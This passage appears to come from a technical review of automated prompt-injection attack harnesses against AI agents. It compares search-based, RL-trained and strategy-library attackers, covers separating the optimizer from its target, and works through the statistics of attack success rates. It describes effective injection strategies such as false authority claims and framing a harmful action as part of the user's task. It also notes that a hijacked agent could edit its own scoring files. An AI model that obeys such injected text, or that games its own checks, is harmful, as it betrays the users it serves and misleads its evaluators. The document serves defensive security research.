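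Some of the weaker model's failures were refusals. In early tests with GPT-5-mini, 37% of searches ended with no injection because the model refused to write one, and another 10% ended with refusal text in place of an attack. Changes to the model's instructions and to the judge's scoring reduced the combined share from about 47% to 23%. The model also sometimes wrote injections that warned the target about the attack. If a harness doesn't record refusals, these failed searches can look like evidence that the target is secure.

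TAP's tree may also have contributed less than its results suggest. Against Qwen3-4B, generic text claiming special authority often worked at the first level of the tree, after one or two attempts. In those cases, GPT-5's first draft was enough. When GPT-5 was the target, it usually ignored such claims. The attacks that succeeded against it made the harmful action look like part of the user's task, and finding them probably depended more on the search.

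Universal texts did as well as texts written for one task. Hofer and colleagues suggest that working on several tasks at once helps the search avoid ideas that look good on one task but lead nowhere. Universal TAP worked nearly as well on Qwen's travel tasks as on the tasks used in its search, but it never succeeded on GPT-5's travel tasks.

The paper also reports that universal TAP broke 30.0% of the pairs on GPT-5 in "four attempts", although its average success rate was 4.7% per rollout. Each attempt is a complete optimization run followed by six rollouts, so each pair was tested 24 times, for 1,920 rollouts in all. At the same success rate, four rollouts per pair could have broken at most 18.8% of the pairs, even if no two successes fell on the same pair.

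About 90 of those rollouts (4.7%) succeeded, spread over 24 of the 80 pairs, or nearly four successes per broken pair. Single-task TAP had about 86 successes on only about 11 pairs, or nearly eight per pair, so it broke fewer pairs but exploited them more reliably.

The paper doesn't state how many of an injection's six rollouts had to succeed for a pair to count as broken. Requiring four would take at least 96 successes across 24 pairs, slightly more than the total number of successes, so the threshold must have been lower and was probably one.

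### Attackers trained by reinforcement learning

TAP and GCG keep nothing from one search to the next, whereas reinforcement learning trains the attacker model over many practice cases. RL-Hammer and PISmith both use a method called GRPO, or group relative policy optimization. A training step goes roughly like this:

1. The attacker writes a group of injections for the same case.
2. The harness tries each one and gives it a reward.
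3. The training software calculates an advantage for each injection: (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation.
4. It adjusts the weights to make injections with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the attacker writes eight injections for the email assistant and two succeed. Each success gets a reward of 1 and each failure gets 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two successful texts get an advantage of +1.73 and the six failures get −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker has no signal to learn from. This happens often with a strong target, so an attacker can use thousands of rollouts without improving.

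According to Damianakis and Psounis, RL-Hammer and PISmith reward the attacker for successful injections. PISmith also uses entropy regularization, which encourages the attacker to vary its output and makes training more stable. The attacker is then more likely to find a successful injection before it settles on one approach.

The optimizer in "Learning to Inject" is a small model that writes an ending for a fixed template. Ma and colleagues turn the yes-or-no result into a more detailed reward by comparing each new text with the best one so far. Two texts that both fail can then earn different rewards, so the model can learn from failed attempts.

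Climbing the Hill also trains an attacker, starting with weak targets, where some attacks succeed, and moving to stronger ones as the attacker improves. OpenAI's GPT-Red trains against targets that are also learning.

Training an attacker requires many more rollouts than refining a few texts. PISmith's published settings for AgentDojo pair seven attacker goals with 40 user tasks and use 16 injections per pair in each of ten passes through the data, for a total of 7 × 40 × 10 × 16 = 44,800 rollouts. The extra rollouts may be worthwhile if the attacker can be reused on many cases, but less so if a new target requires new training.

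### What an equal budget leaves out

Ma and colleagues compared AutoDojo with the earlier attacks TopicAttack, RL-Hammer, PISmith and AgentVigil on 389 AgentDojo cases. They gave every method as many rollouts as AutoDojo uses in six iterations. On an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, AutoDojo succeeded in 52.4% of cases, while the best of the earlier attacks succeeded in 23.1%.

This budget especially disadvantaged the trained attackers. Testing six new texts across 389 cases takes roughly 2,300 rollouts, about a twentieth of PISmith's published training schedule. When Ma and colleagues trained RL-Hammer and PISmith on their full schedules, both improved against nearly every defence, but AutoDojo was still the strongest attack against eight defences.

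AutoDojo's seeds also included texts from two competing attacks, TopicAttack and RL-Hammer. This is a reasonable way to build an attack, since a real attacker could do the same. But it means the experiment tests how well AutoDojo improves on existing attacks, and doesn't show that it would beat them if it started from scratch.

AgentDojo's own fixed template, used without any search, succeeded in 58.6% of the same cases, a higher rate than AutoDojo's and over twice that of the best earlier adaptive attack. The template was also one of AutoDojo's seeds, so the search would have done at least as well by returning it unchanged. Ma and colleagues prohibited this because they wanted to measure what the optimizer could add.

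That rule makes sense for studying new attacks, but it gives a poor estimate of what an attacker could achieve. They acknowledge that a real attacker would use whichever text worked best, old or new. A harness should therefore report the best seed as well as the output of its search.

### Attackers that keep a library of strategies

An attacker can learn from earlier cases without changing its weights. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes PIMiner, which stores what it has learned in text files. Each file describes one strategy, with a general template, examples, the tasks and models the strategy suits, and the conditions under which it fails.

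For each new case, PIMiner does the following:

1. A model called the router reads summaries of the files and chooses up to three that suit the case.
2. An attacker model uses them to write an injection and revises it over at most ten attempts. It also has notes from other cases in the same test.
3. After all the cases are finished, a model called the digester updates the library. It adds successful examples to existing files, creates a file for anything new, and records repeated failures.

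Wang and colleagues built the library from 40 cases, 20 from AgentDojo and 20 from IPI Arena, a benchmark based on a public hacking competition. They made up to ten attempts at each case on each of four target models, for at most 40 × 4 × 10 = 1,600 rollouts. They put the cost of querying the targets at about $20, excluding the Claude subscription used to run the attacker.

To find out whether the library helped, one experiment removed parts of PIMiner and tested it on 21 other IPI Arena cases against four targets it hadn't practised on. Together, the library and the notes from other cases raised the average success rate by 19.8 percentage points with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the attacker and 17.8 points with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each kind of memory also helped on its own. This is fairly good evidence for the approach, because the attacker model stayed the same within each comparison.

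The paper's comparison with other methods is less controlled. On InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark, PIMiner succeeded in every case against GPT-4o-mini, compared with 40% for TAP and 24% for PAIR. The PIMiner team ran only its own system and took the other figures from the PISmith paper. PIMiner used Claude Opus 4.7, a strong and expensive attacker model. The choice of attacker model greatly affected TAP's results in Hofer and colleagues' tests, so part of PIMiner's advantage over TAP and PAIR may have come from Opus.

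On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, PIMiner broke 73% of cases and PISmith broke 78%, where a case counts as broken if any of ten injections worked. PIMiner was tested on only 30 cases, so the five-point gap could easily be due to chance. PISmith's result is also far above those in Ma and colleagues' equal-budget test, where no earlier attack exceeded 23.1% on the same model. The training budget, the selection of cases and the number of attempts all differed.

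### Searching for different attacks

All these methods optimize for success rate, so they tend to reuse whatever has already worked. AutoPI also looks for different kinds of injection that work. It uses a catalogue called PIAtlas, which divides injections into six classes, 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques according to how they are written. One class imitates the structure of a conversation, for example, and another uses social pressure.

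The full version of AutoPI has three stages for each scenario, meaning a user task paired with an attacker goal:

1. It tries a fixed seed.
2. It writes and tests one short injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques.
3. It writes up to three variations of each injection that failed, using feedback from a judge model.

The search makes at most 1 + 132 + 3 × 132 = 529 attempts and normally stops at the first success. A second version skips the catalogue and revises the seed up to 600 times.

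Damianakis and Psounis compared these versions with PIMiner, Climbing the Hill and AutoDojo on AgentDojo, using Qwen3.6-35B as the target. They aimed to give every attacker the same computing budget as AutoPI's full version, including any training, but AutoDojo used about three times that much. AutoDojo also doesn't support the Workspace tasks, so the table also gives results without those tasks.

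| Attack | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken | Broken without Workspace | Techniques that worked, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed template | 1 | 10.4% | 24.6% | 5 |
| AutoDojo | 99 per injection point, plus 5 replays | – | 62.2% | 21 |
| PIMiner | 32 | 57.3% | 81.7% | 22 |
| Climbing the Hill | 41 | 84.1% | 96.9% | 21 |
| AutoPI, full version | 529 | 42.9% | 73.6% | 31 |
| AutoPI, revising the seed | 601 | 68.2% | 86.9% | 20 |

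Climbing the Hill broke the most scenarios by a wide margin, and it broke 42.6% of them on its first attempt. Over 99% of its successful injections claimed some form of authority. AutoPI's full version broke only about half as many scenarios but used more techniques. When AutoPI revised the seed, it broke more scenarios and used fewer techniques, because nearly all of its successful texts kept part of the seed.

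The number of attempts differs so much because Damianakis and Psounis compared the methods by the number of tokens the models generated. PIMiner's attacker writes about 10,000 tokens per attempt. AutoPI writes much less, so it can make many more attempts with the same number of tokens. This comparison is fair when the researcher runs all the models on the same hardware. If access to the target is expensive or limited, PIMiner looks better, since it broke 65.4% of scenarios in 100 attempts, while AutoPI's best version needed 601 attempts to reach 68.2%.

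The variety of attacks matters. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts. When the attacker had to use one technique that imitates the structure of a conversation, the model withstood it in only 36%. The general attacker had apparently not made full use of that technique.

Variety also matters if developers plan to train a model on the attacks. In another cited study, researchers added attacks that mostly followed two templates to a model's training, and the success rate of a different family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. A developer who used only the most successful attacks could therefore produce a model that resists those attacks but remains vulnerable to others.

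AutoPI searches with the same catalogue of techniques that Damianakis and Psounis use to measure variety, which gives it an obvious advantage in the technique count. They checked this advantage in several ways. With 98 successful injections from each attacker, AutoPI's full version covered an average of 22.9 techniques, compared with 20.4 for PIMiner and 16.5 for Climbing the Hill. That lead over PIMiner is much smaller than it appears in the table. A separate measure of how much the texts differ, which didn't use the catalogue, showed no clear winner between AutoPI and PIMiner across all scenarios.

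The search methods had similar results against Claude Haiku 5.5. AutoPI broke 6 of 97 scenarios, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill broke 5 each, and the fixed template broke 4. On the 57 scenarios that AutoDojo could run, AutoPI broke 6 and AutoDojo broke 4. The paper describes AutoPI's success rate as 20% to 50% higher than its rivals', but the difference is one or two scenarios. AutoPI also had at least 529 attempts per scenario in this test, compared with 100 for Climbing the Hill and 30 for AutoDojo.

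## Keeping the optimizer apart from the target

The optimizer and the target run inside the same harness, often on the same computer and sometimes on the same language model. If the harness doesn't keep the two apart, the optimizer may succeed in ways no real outsider could, or fail for reasons unrelated to the target's security. The separation covers the code each side can run, the information the optimizer receives, the tasks it practises on and the model it practises against.

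### Separate code

Suppose the optimizer attacking the email assistant is a coding agent with a terminal on the machine that holds the simulated mailbox. It could put a message in the sent folder itself. The success check would find the message and record a successful attack, although the assistant had done nothing wrong. The optimizer should therefore control only the text at the injection point, and separate code should place the text, run the target and check the result.

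Tools often return structured data, in which punctuation marks the start and end of each field, so an injection with the wrong punctuation could break the structure or spill into a neighbouring field. MetaPI, by Wang and colleagues, turns ordinary agent benchmarks into security tests and checks for this problem each time it inserts an injection. The altered result must still be readable as structured data, and the injected text must not be in a field's name. If the check fails, MetaPI tries again with the special characters neutralised, and cancels the delivery if that fails too.

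A hijacked target agent with a command line might also edit the files that determine its score. On Terminal-Bench, MetaPI copies the tests for the user's task into the agent's container only after the agent has finished, so the agent can't read or change them.

MetaPI writes the injection into the tool result before any defence processes it. If a harness added the injection after a filter had run, even an excellent filter would appear useless because it would never have processed the text.

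Separate code also makes attacks reusable. DoomArena's gateway keeps attacks independent of the environment, and MetaPI lets a researcher replace the search algorithm without changing how the harness delivers or grades injections. AutoDojo accepts a new attack as a starting text or as a short description in the optimizer's list of strategies. Ma and colleagues ran AutoDojo's search on a second benchmark, AgentDyn, which has 560 cases involving code repositories, shopping and everyday errands.

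MetaPI also separates the final test from the search. During the search, it replays a recorded run up to the injection and then lets the agent act for a limited number of steps. In the final test, the agent starts from the beginning, with any defence already running. The results for an agent without a defence were as follows.

| Benchmark | Attacks that worked during the search | Attacks that worked in the final test |
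|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | 73% | 50.0% |
| VitaBench | 76% | 45.9% |
| Terminal-Bench | 71% | 44.4% |

The two columns don't cover exactly the same attacks, because the final figures include only tasks that Wang and colleagues used to compare defences. Some attacks probably also worked once by luck, and in some final runs the agent took another route and never reached the injection. But every gap is above 20 points, so reporting the search results as a success rate would have made the agent look much easier to attack.

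### What the optimizer may know

Whatever a harness tells its optimizer becomes part of the threat model. The published harnesses make quite different choices.

| Setting | User's task | Tools | Installed defence | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDojo | Unknown | Only the calls needed for the attacker goal | Unknown, apart from general types of defence | Unknown |
| Hofer and colleagues, single-task | Known, along with the state of the environment | Known | None installed | Known for GCG, unknown for TAP |
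| Hofer and colleagues, universal | Unknown, apart from a set of practice tasks | Known | None installed | Known for GCG, unknown for TAP |
| MetaPI | Known, along with a recording of an ordinary run | The calls in the recording and the one needed for the goal | Optional description | Unknown |

AutoDojo's attacker is the closest to an outsider, but it still has some inside information. Its instructions include the tool calls that would carry out the attacker's goal and the condition the success check will test. An outsider might not know the tools' names. The optimizer also receives the document surrounding the injection and a general description of the agent's job, such as personal banking.

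MetaPI's optional description explains how the defence works, based on public information. If the defence runs during the search, the optimizer can also learn which text the defence deleted or which call it blocked. Even with this information, the attacker can't change the agent or write anywhere except its chosen field.

A harness can easily give the optimizer more information than its designers intended, because it holds the user's request, the defence's logs and the target's reasoning in one place. If the email optimizer received the user's request by mistake, the harness would report a higher success rate than a stranger without access to that request could achieve.

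The case for giving the attacker full knowledge comes from Kerckhoffs's principle, an 1883 rule in cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Hofer and colleagues apply this to the agent's design, including its prompt templates and tool descriptions. Many defences have public code, so an attacker can install one and practise attacking it. A defence that depends on secrecy may also stop working once somebody describes it online.

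The case for restricting the optimizer's knowledge is that most attackers are outsiders. Ma and colleagues argue that the team that broke twelve defences, with full knowledge of them and ample resources, showed what was breakable in principle, while AutoDojo gives a more practical estimate. Their attacker needs only somewhere to post text and enough money to rent a good language model. A company choosing between two defences that an expert can break would want to know if outsiders usually fail against one of them.

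An optimizer with full knowledge of the target may still not find the strongest attack, because it has to use that knowledge well. AutoDojo's attacks became slightly less successful when the optimizer received the PIGuard filter's internal scores. If a fully informed attack fails, the defence may be strong or the optimizer may be poor.

A claim that a defence is secure should rest on the full-knowledge test, since attackers can learn about it after its release. The restricted test is better for estimating what outsiders can do now. A harness that can give the optimizer each piece of information or withhold it can run both tests, and comparing the results shows how much the defence relies on secrecy.

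### Practising on one task and testing on another

Suppose the optimizer makes 50 attempts to attack the email assistant while it handles one particular request, then reports that its best injection works. This result measures the danger from an attacker who knows the request and can practice on it. To estimate the danger from an attacker who doesn't know the request, the harness has to test the injection on requests that weren't used in the search, just as machine-learning researchers test models on data kept out of training.

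Hiding the wording of the requests from the optimizer doesn't prevent it from fitting injections to them. AutoDojo's optimizer never reads the requests, but its search favours injections that succeed on many of them. The reported rates cover all 389 cases in three of AgentDojo's environments, so the requests used to optimize the injection appear to overlap with those used to test it. The chosen injection may therefore work better on those requests than on new ones.

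Hofer and colleagues tested this more directly. They grouped the results of their universal attacks by how much of each test case had appeared among the 18 practice pairs:

- both the user task and the attacker goal had appeared in practice;
- only one of them had;
- neither had, but the environment was familiar;
- the case came from the Travel environment, which they had left out of practice entirely.

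TAP's injections remained effective in Travel on Qwen3-4B but never worked there on GPT-5. But in the familiar environments, they worked at least as well on GPT-5 with new combinations as with the practice pairs. GCG's injections lost more of their effectiveness on Qwen3-4B than TAP's did, which suggests that GCG's strings of odd tokens depended on the surrounding text.

The paper reports that TAP's average success rate in Travel was about 21%. TAP had only two target models and GPT-5's rate was zero, so Qwen's must have been about 42%. According to the abstract, universal attacks transfer effectively to new domains, but these results support that only for Qwen.

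The zero for GPT-5 came from 480 rollouts (24 for each of 20 pairs), so it's unlikely to be bad luck. Hofer and colleagues interpret it as overfitting to the practice environments, but GPT-5 may instead resist almost any injection in Travel. Attacks written for the Travel tasks would help distinguish these explanations. If those also failed, overfitting wouldn't be needed to explain the zero.

Injections can work across tasks partly because the agent already has most of the information it needs. The email assistant's instructions explain how to send a message, so the injection only has to persuade the model to act. Hofer and colleagues' universal attacks use this by placing the same opening and ending around any attacker's goal.

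An optimizer can also carry information from one case to another. The red-teaming agent in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* stores which attacks worked and how others failed, sorted by risk, goal and threat model. This saves rollouts, but attacks on later cases build on the attempts made on earlier ones. If the hundredth case takes only three attempts, that count leaves out the earlier attempts that helped break it. A harness that reports attempts per case should either clear the memory between cases or include the earlier rollouts in the count.

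### Practising on a substitute model

An optimizer can develop an attack on a substitute model and then use it on the target. The substitute may be cheaper to run, and if its weights are public, the optimizer can use gradients. But the attack may work less well on the target, so a failed attack can make the target look safer than it is.

Hofer and colleagues measured how well GCG injections optimized on Qwen3-4B transfer to other models. They used 20 pairs of user tasks and attacker goals, chose injections that had worked at least once on Qwen3-4B, and tried them unchanged on seven other models.

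| Target | Injections for one task | Universal injections |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, used in the search | 61.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.7% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 24.4% | 29.6% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 21.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | under 2% | under 2% |

The injections still worked fairly often on much larger Qwen models but rarely on models from other companies, so size alone doesn't explain the failures. Hofer and colleagues point to differences in architecture and training. Within the Qwen family, universal injections also transferred better than injections for one task. On Qwen3-32B, they kept about three-quarters of their original success rate, compared with two-fifths for the single-task injections. An injection that has to work on many tasks may depend less on one model's quirks.

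TAP, which searched against GPT-5 directly, broke 30% of the pairs at least once, whereas testing with only these injections would have suggested that GPT-5 was almost immune. The search method also differed, so the gap may not be due to the substitute alone, but it does show that a failed transfer is weak evidence of security.

The abstract says that attacks found on small open models don't transfer to frontier models, but the experiment covered only GCG's injections. TAP's readable injections might transfer better. However, in a public red-teaming competition that Hofer and colleagues cite, 95 attacks that had succeeded on Qwen failed on every closed model, which is some evidence against this.

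A weak substitute can also end the search too soon. TAP stops when it finds an injection that works, and against Qwen3-4B that was often a blunt claim of authority. An optimizer run against Qwen may therefore stop before it tries the disguised injections that sometimes worked on GPT-5. A substitute about as resistant as the real target should give better results, and optimizing against several models at once might also help.

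*DTap* tests eight agents with a fixed set of attacks, all of which had first succeeded against a surrogate agent, such as OpenAI's agent framework running GPT-5.1. Adapting each attack to each tested agent over up to ten rounds could have taken ten times as many rollouts. Using fixed attacks also gives every agent the same test.

DTap's attacks transferred much better than GCG's, with success rates between 17.7% and 55.7% for an outside attacker. When the researchers gave the agents the malicious goals directly, with no attack text, almost all of the agents refused, so the attacks made a large difference. DTap used a stronger substitute than Hofer and colleagues did, wrote more readable text and could inject it in more places, any of which might explain the better transfer.

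Claude Code's 25.2% rate is the share of attacks that succeeded against it even though the optimizer had designed them for a different agent, the surrogate. An attacker who could also adapt the failed attacks to Claude Code would probably do better on the same goals. But the benchmark leaves out any goal for which the optimizer never found an attack that worked on the surrogate, and including those harder goals could lower the rate. The published figure is therefore closer to a minimum for the selected goals than to an estimate for all the goals an attacker might have.

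The surrogate also complicates comparisons between target models. GPT-5.4 had a lower attack success rate than GPT-5.2 in the same framework, but it may be more secure or may just have less in common with GPT-5.1. *DTap* reports GPT-5.1's utility but omits the model from the main table of attack results, so it's hard to tell how much the success rate fell when the attacks were moved to a new model. Some attacks would probably have failed even if rerun on GPT-5.1, as about a third did in Jain and colleagues' replays.

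The search can also use a substitute for a model inside a defence. Two of the defences Ma and colleagues tested, Progent and DRIFT, use a second language model to work out which actions the user's request allows. To save money, AutoDojo's search used GPT-OSS-120B in that role, but the final tests used GPT-4o. Ma and colleagues treat the resulting attack success rates as lower bounds. Both defences did well in the study, but an attacker who practised against GPT-4o might have succeeded more often.

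### The model that writes the attacks

A success rate also depends on how good the attacking model is. In Hofer and colleagues' tests of TAP, a stronger attacker helped more with universal attacks than with attacks on a single task. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the attacker multiplied the universal success rate against GPT-5 by 11.8 and the single-task rate by 1.6. The researchers suggest that writing one injection for many tasks requires more skill, and that the weaker model produces ideas that work only in particular cases.

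The factor of 11.8 is imprecise because GPT-5-mini's universal attacks succeeded in only about 8 of 1,920 rollouts on GPT-5. GPT-5 was also attacking itself in that comparison, and may be good at writing text that works on itself. Testing an equally capable attacker from another company would help separate this advantage from general ability.

AutoDojo was less sensitive to the choice of model. Against the agent with the PIGuard filter, it lost at most 3.1 points when either of two DeepSeek models replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the optimizer. This may be because AutoDojo starts from existing attacks, so the optimizer has to generate less from scratch.

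A capable model can still be a poor attacker if it refuses to write injections. In MetaPI's tests on AppWorld, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K3 and Claude Sonnet 5 each had success rates of at least 50% as attackers, while GPT-5.6 Luna had 29%, which Wang and colleagues attribute to refusals. AppWorld has only about 50 attacks, so the gap is roughly ten of them, but a developer who used only GPT-5.6 Luna could have judged the target safer than it was.

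Refusals can be hard to detect automatically. Hofer and colleagues got GPT-5-mini to refuse less often, partly by describing the work as a defensive security assessment. Afterwards, only 2% of searches ended with no injection, but 21% ended with a correctly formatted refusal in place of the injection, twice the earlier share. A harness that checked only the format would have passed most of the remaining refusals to the target as if they were attacks.

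If the attacker model refuses in 23% of searches and succeeds in 40% of the others, a harness that counts refusals as failed attacks reports a success rate of 31%. A real attacker would try another model, so harnesses should record refusals separately and repeat those cases with a model that will write the injection.

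## Turning attempts into a vulnerability rate

A test of one agent can take thousands of rollouts, and the success check marks each one as a success or a failure. Researchers then summarize these results in a few rates. The same results can produce very different rates depending on whether researchers count attempts or test cases, and whether they allow the attacker one attempt at each case or two hundred.

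### Attack success, utility and stealth

The attack success rate (ASR) per attempt is the share of all attempts that succeed, while the ASR per test case is the share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeds. The per-case rate can only rise as the attacker keeps trying, so it means little without the number of attempts, which is the k in "ASR at k". Researchers also measure the agent's utility with and without an injection. The stealth rate is the share of cases in which the attacker reaches the goal and the agent also completes the user's task.

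The DoomArena results of Boisvert and colleagues show why one rate isn't enough.

| Agent and attacker | ASR | Utility without attack | Utility under attack | Stealth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, hostile airline customer | 2.7% | 44.0% | 39.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o, hostile airline customer | 29.3% | 47.3% | 32.0% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o, hostile retail catalogue | 34.8% | 51.3% | 39.1% | 14.8% |
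| GPT-4o, hostile retail catalogue, with a guardrail | 2.0% | 15.9% | 9.9% | 0.6% |

The agent gave the customer's details to the hostile catalogue in 34.8% of tasks, and in 14.8% of all tasks it did so while also completing the customer's request. So in about two in five successful attacks, the customer got the right result and had no obvious reason to suspect anything. The second figure, the stealth rate, is less useful in the airline tests, where the customer is the attacker and there is no innocent user who might notice the attack.

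The guardrail is a second model that aborts the task when it detects an attack. It cut the attack success rate from 34.8% to 2.0%, which is excellent on that measure alone, but it also cut utility from 51.3% to 15.9% in runs with no attack. DoomArena counts an aborted task as a failure, so the guardrail was probably stopping many harmless requests.

If a developer doesn't publish a stealth rate, the attack success rate (ASR) and utility under attack can sometimes set a minimum for it. If attacks succeed in 60% of cases and the agent completes the user's task in 70%, both must happen in at least 30%. In *Muse Glimmer 30B*, Meta reports an ASR of 28.4% and utility under attack of 94.2%, which would put the stealth rate at 22.6% or more. This holds only if both figures describe the same rollouts. They may not, because utility is exactly 94.2% at all four of the model's reasoning settings, while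 the ASR varies.

### Estimating success over several attempts

In the earlier email assistant example, the harness made 10 attempts on each of 20 tasks, and 12 of the 200 attempts succeeded. If the harness repeated the same procedure each time, the researcher could find the ASR at 3 by using only the first three attempts on each task, but ignoring the other seven would waste most of the data.

A better method uses every attempt. For a task with n attempts and c successes, the estimated chance of at least one success in k attempts is

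1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, there are 120 ways to choose three attempts, and 35 of them contain only failures. The estimate is 1 − 35/120, or 70.8%.

If the 12 successes fall on five tasks, the calculation might look like this.

| Number of tasks | Successes in 10 attempts, per task | Estimated chance of a success in 3 attempts, per task |
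|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 96.7% |
| 1 | 3 | 70.8% |
| 3 | 1 | 30.0% |
| 15 | 0 | 0% |

The average over all 20 tasks is 12.9%, which is the estimated ASR at 3.

Treating 3 successes in 10 as an exact probability of 30% and calculating 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7% gives an estimate that is too low on average, especially when n is small. The formula with combinations avoids this bias by averaging over every possible set of three attempts. It needs at least k attempts on each task, so it can't estimate ASR at 100 from ten attempts.

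*Prompt Injection Workbench* reports that Prompt Siren calculates this estimate, called pass@k, for both attacks and the user's tasks. For the user's tasks, the plain average over runs is usually more informative, because someone who asks an assistant to pay a bill needs it to work that time and gains little from knowing that it would work at least once in ten attempts.

The formula also assumes that the order of the attempts doesn't matter, but it does in an adaptive search, because the optimizer writes the tenth injection after learning from nine failures. A researcher can instead count how many cases the search had broken by its kth attempt, as Jain and colleagues did for each round of their battles.

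Another solution is to repeat the whole search and count each search as one attempt, as Hofer and colleagues did. Rerunning one finished injection doesn't add independent attempts in the same way, because every rollout uses the same text, with the same strengths and weaknesses.

### Two agents with the same average

If every attempt has the same probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

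1 − (1 − p)^k.

Two hypothetical agents each have an ASR of 5% per attempt. Against the first, each attempt on any task succeeds independently with probability p = 0.05, so its ASR is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, at 10 attempts and over 99% at 100. Against the second, every attack works on 5% of tasks and no attack works on the rest, so its ASR stays at 5% however many times the attacker tries.

A test with one attempt per task can't tell these agents apart, although they need different repairs. The second agent's developer can look for what the vulnerable tasks have in common, but the first agent's developer has no particular task to fix. An attacker who can keep trying will almost certainly succeed against the first agent.

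Published results for Anthropic's Claude models lie between the two extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports results for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the newer indirect prompt injection (IPI) benchmark. The table compares these measurements with the formula's predictions from the one-attempt rate.

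| Model | ASR at 1 | k | ASR at k, predicted from equal p | ASR at k, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6, safeguards off | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The formula is roughly right for Opus 4.5 at 10 attempts but badly wrong at 100. It predicts that attacks will have succeeded in almost every case by then, but over a third of cases were still unbroken. The most likely explanation is that some cases are much easier to break than others. The easy ones break early, so later attempts go mostly to the hard ones.

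If attempts are independent, the formula gives the highest ASR at k possible for a given average one-attempt rate, and any variation between cases makes the actual ASR lower. An attacker who learns between attempts could exceed it. The one-attempt rate is therefore a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do, and the risk from 100 attempts is better measured by running 100 attempts.

Variation between cases also affects how a researcher should allocate a fixed number of rollouts. Suppose a harness tests the second imaginary agent on 20 randomly chosen tasks. There is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that none of them is vulnerable. The harness would then report 0%, even if it ran each task a thousand times. More rollouts per task make the rate for those 20 tasks more precise, but the researcher needs to test more tasks to learn how the agent does on others.

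A large k can also magnify small errors in the success check, so a check that seems accurate enough for single attempts can be useless for long searches. If a judge model wrongly reports success in 1% of failed attempts, a perfectly secure agent has an 87% chance of appearing broken at least once in 200 attempts on a case (1 − 0.99^200).

### The best of several injections

Because an optimizer keeps its highest-scoring injection, luck tends to inflate the winner's score.

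Suppose six injections each have a true success rate of 20%, and the harness tests each on ten cases. An injection gets 2 successes on average, but at least one of the six will often get 4 or more by luck. To find the expected score of the best one, let F(m) be the chance that a single injection gets at most m successes. If the scores are independent, the chance that all six get at most m is F(m)^6. The best injection's expected score is the sum of 1 − F(m)^6 for m from 0 to 9, which is about 3.7 successes. Reporting the best score would therefore give an average success rate of about 37% for an injection that works 20% of the time.

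The bias grows with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of cases. With 100 equally good injections, the expected best score is about 5.5 out of 10. If the harness tests six injections on 100 cases each, the highest measured rate is expected to be only about 25%.

Running the winner again on fresh rollouts, and on new tasks if the claim is about tasks in general, removes the bias.

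The same bias can make a defence look better than it is. If a developer tests six versions of a defence on ten attacks each, and every version truly lets through 20% of attacks, the best-scoring version will let through about 0.6 of its ten on average. Publishing that score would give a vulnerability rate of about 6% when the true rate is 20%.

A case can also be counted as broken if any of the six injections works, which is a valid but different measure. If their successes were independent, the six injections would together break about 74% of cases. That is the right figure for an attacker who can send all six, but it doesn't measure how well any one injection works.

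### What zero successes can establish

Sometimes every attack fails. The true success rate may still be above zero, since a rare success can easily fail to appear in a limited test. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n.

If none of 949 cases succeeds, the upper bound on the true success rate is about 0.3%. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no successes would be below 5%.

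The cases in a real suite are rarely independent, however. The 949 cases in AgentDojo combine 97 user tasks with 35 attacker goals, so many cases share a task or a goal. An agent that refuses to send money to strangers, for example, may resist every case with that goal for the same reason. At the extreme, if all the cases with the same goal succeed or fail together, the test contains only 35 separate results and the bound rises to about 8%. The true uncertainty lies between this bound and the one that assumes independent cases.

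The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. If the scenarios are treated as independent, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is 2.3%. This is a very good result, but it is consistent with an attack that works in one scenario out of fifty.

Even this bound applies only to the attacks that Anthropic used and to similar scenarios. A better attack might succeed where all of those failed. For example, Hofer and colleagues' transferred GCG injections almost never worked on GPT-5, but TAP's sometimes did. A researcher who tried only GCG could have repeated the test thousands of times and still underestimated GPT-5's vulnerability.

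### Developers' published rates

AI companies increasingly publish prompt injection results when they release a model, often in a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and known risks. The table gives some of these results, with the details needed to interpret them. A dash marks a detail that the cited sources leave unclear.

| Model and test | Attacker | Attempts per case | Added safeguards | ASR |
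|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer, AgentDojo | Claude Opus 4.6, revising its attacks | up to 6 | – | 28.4% |
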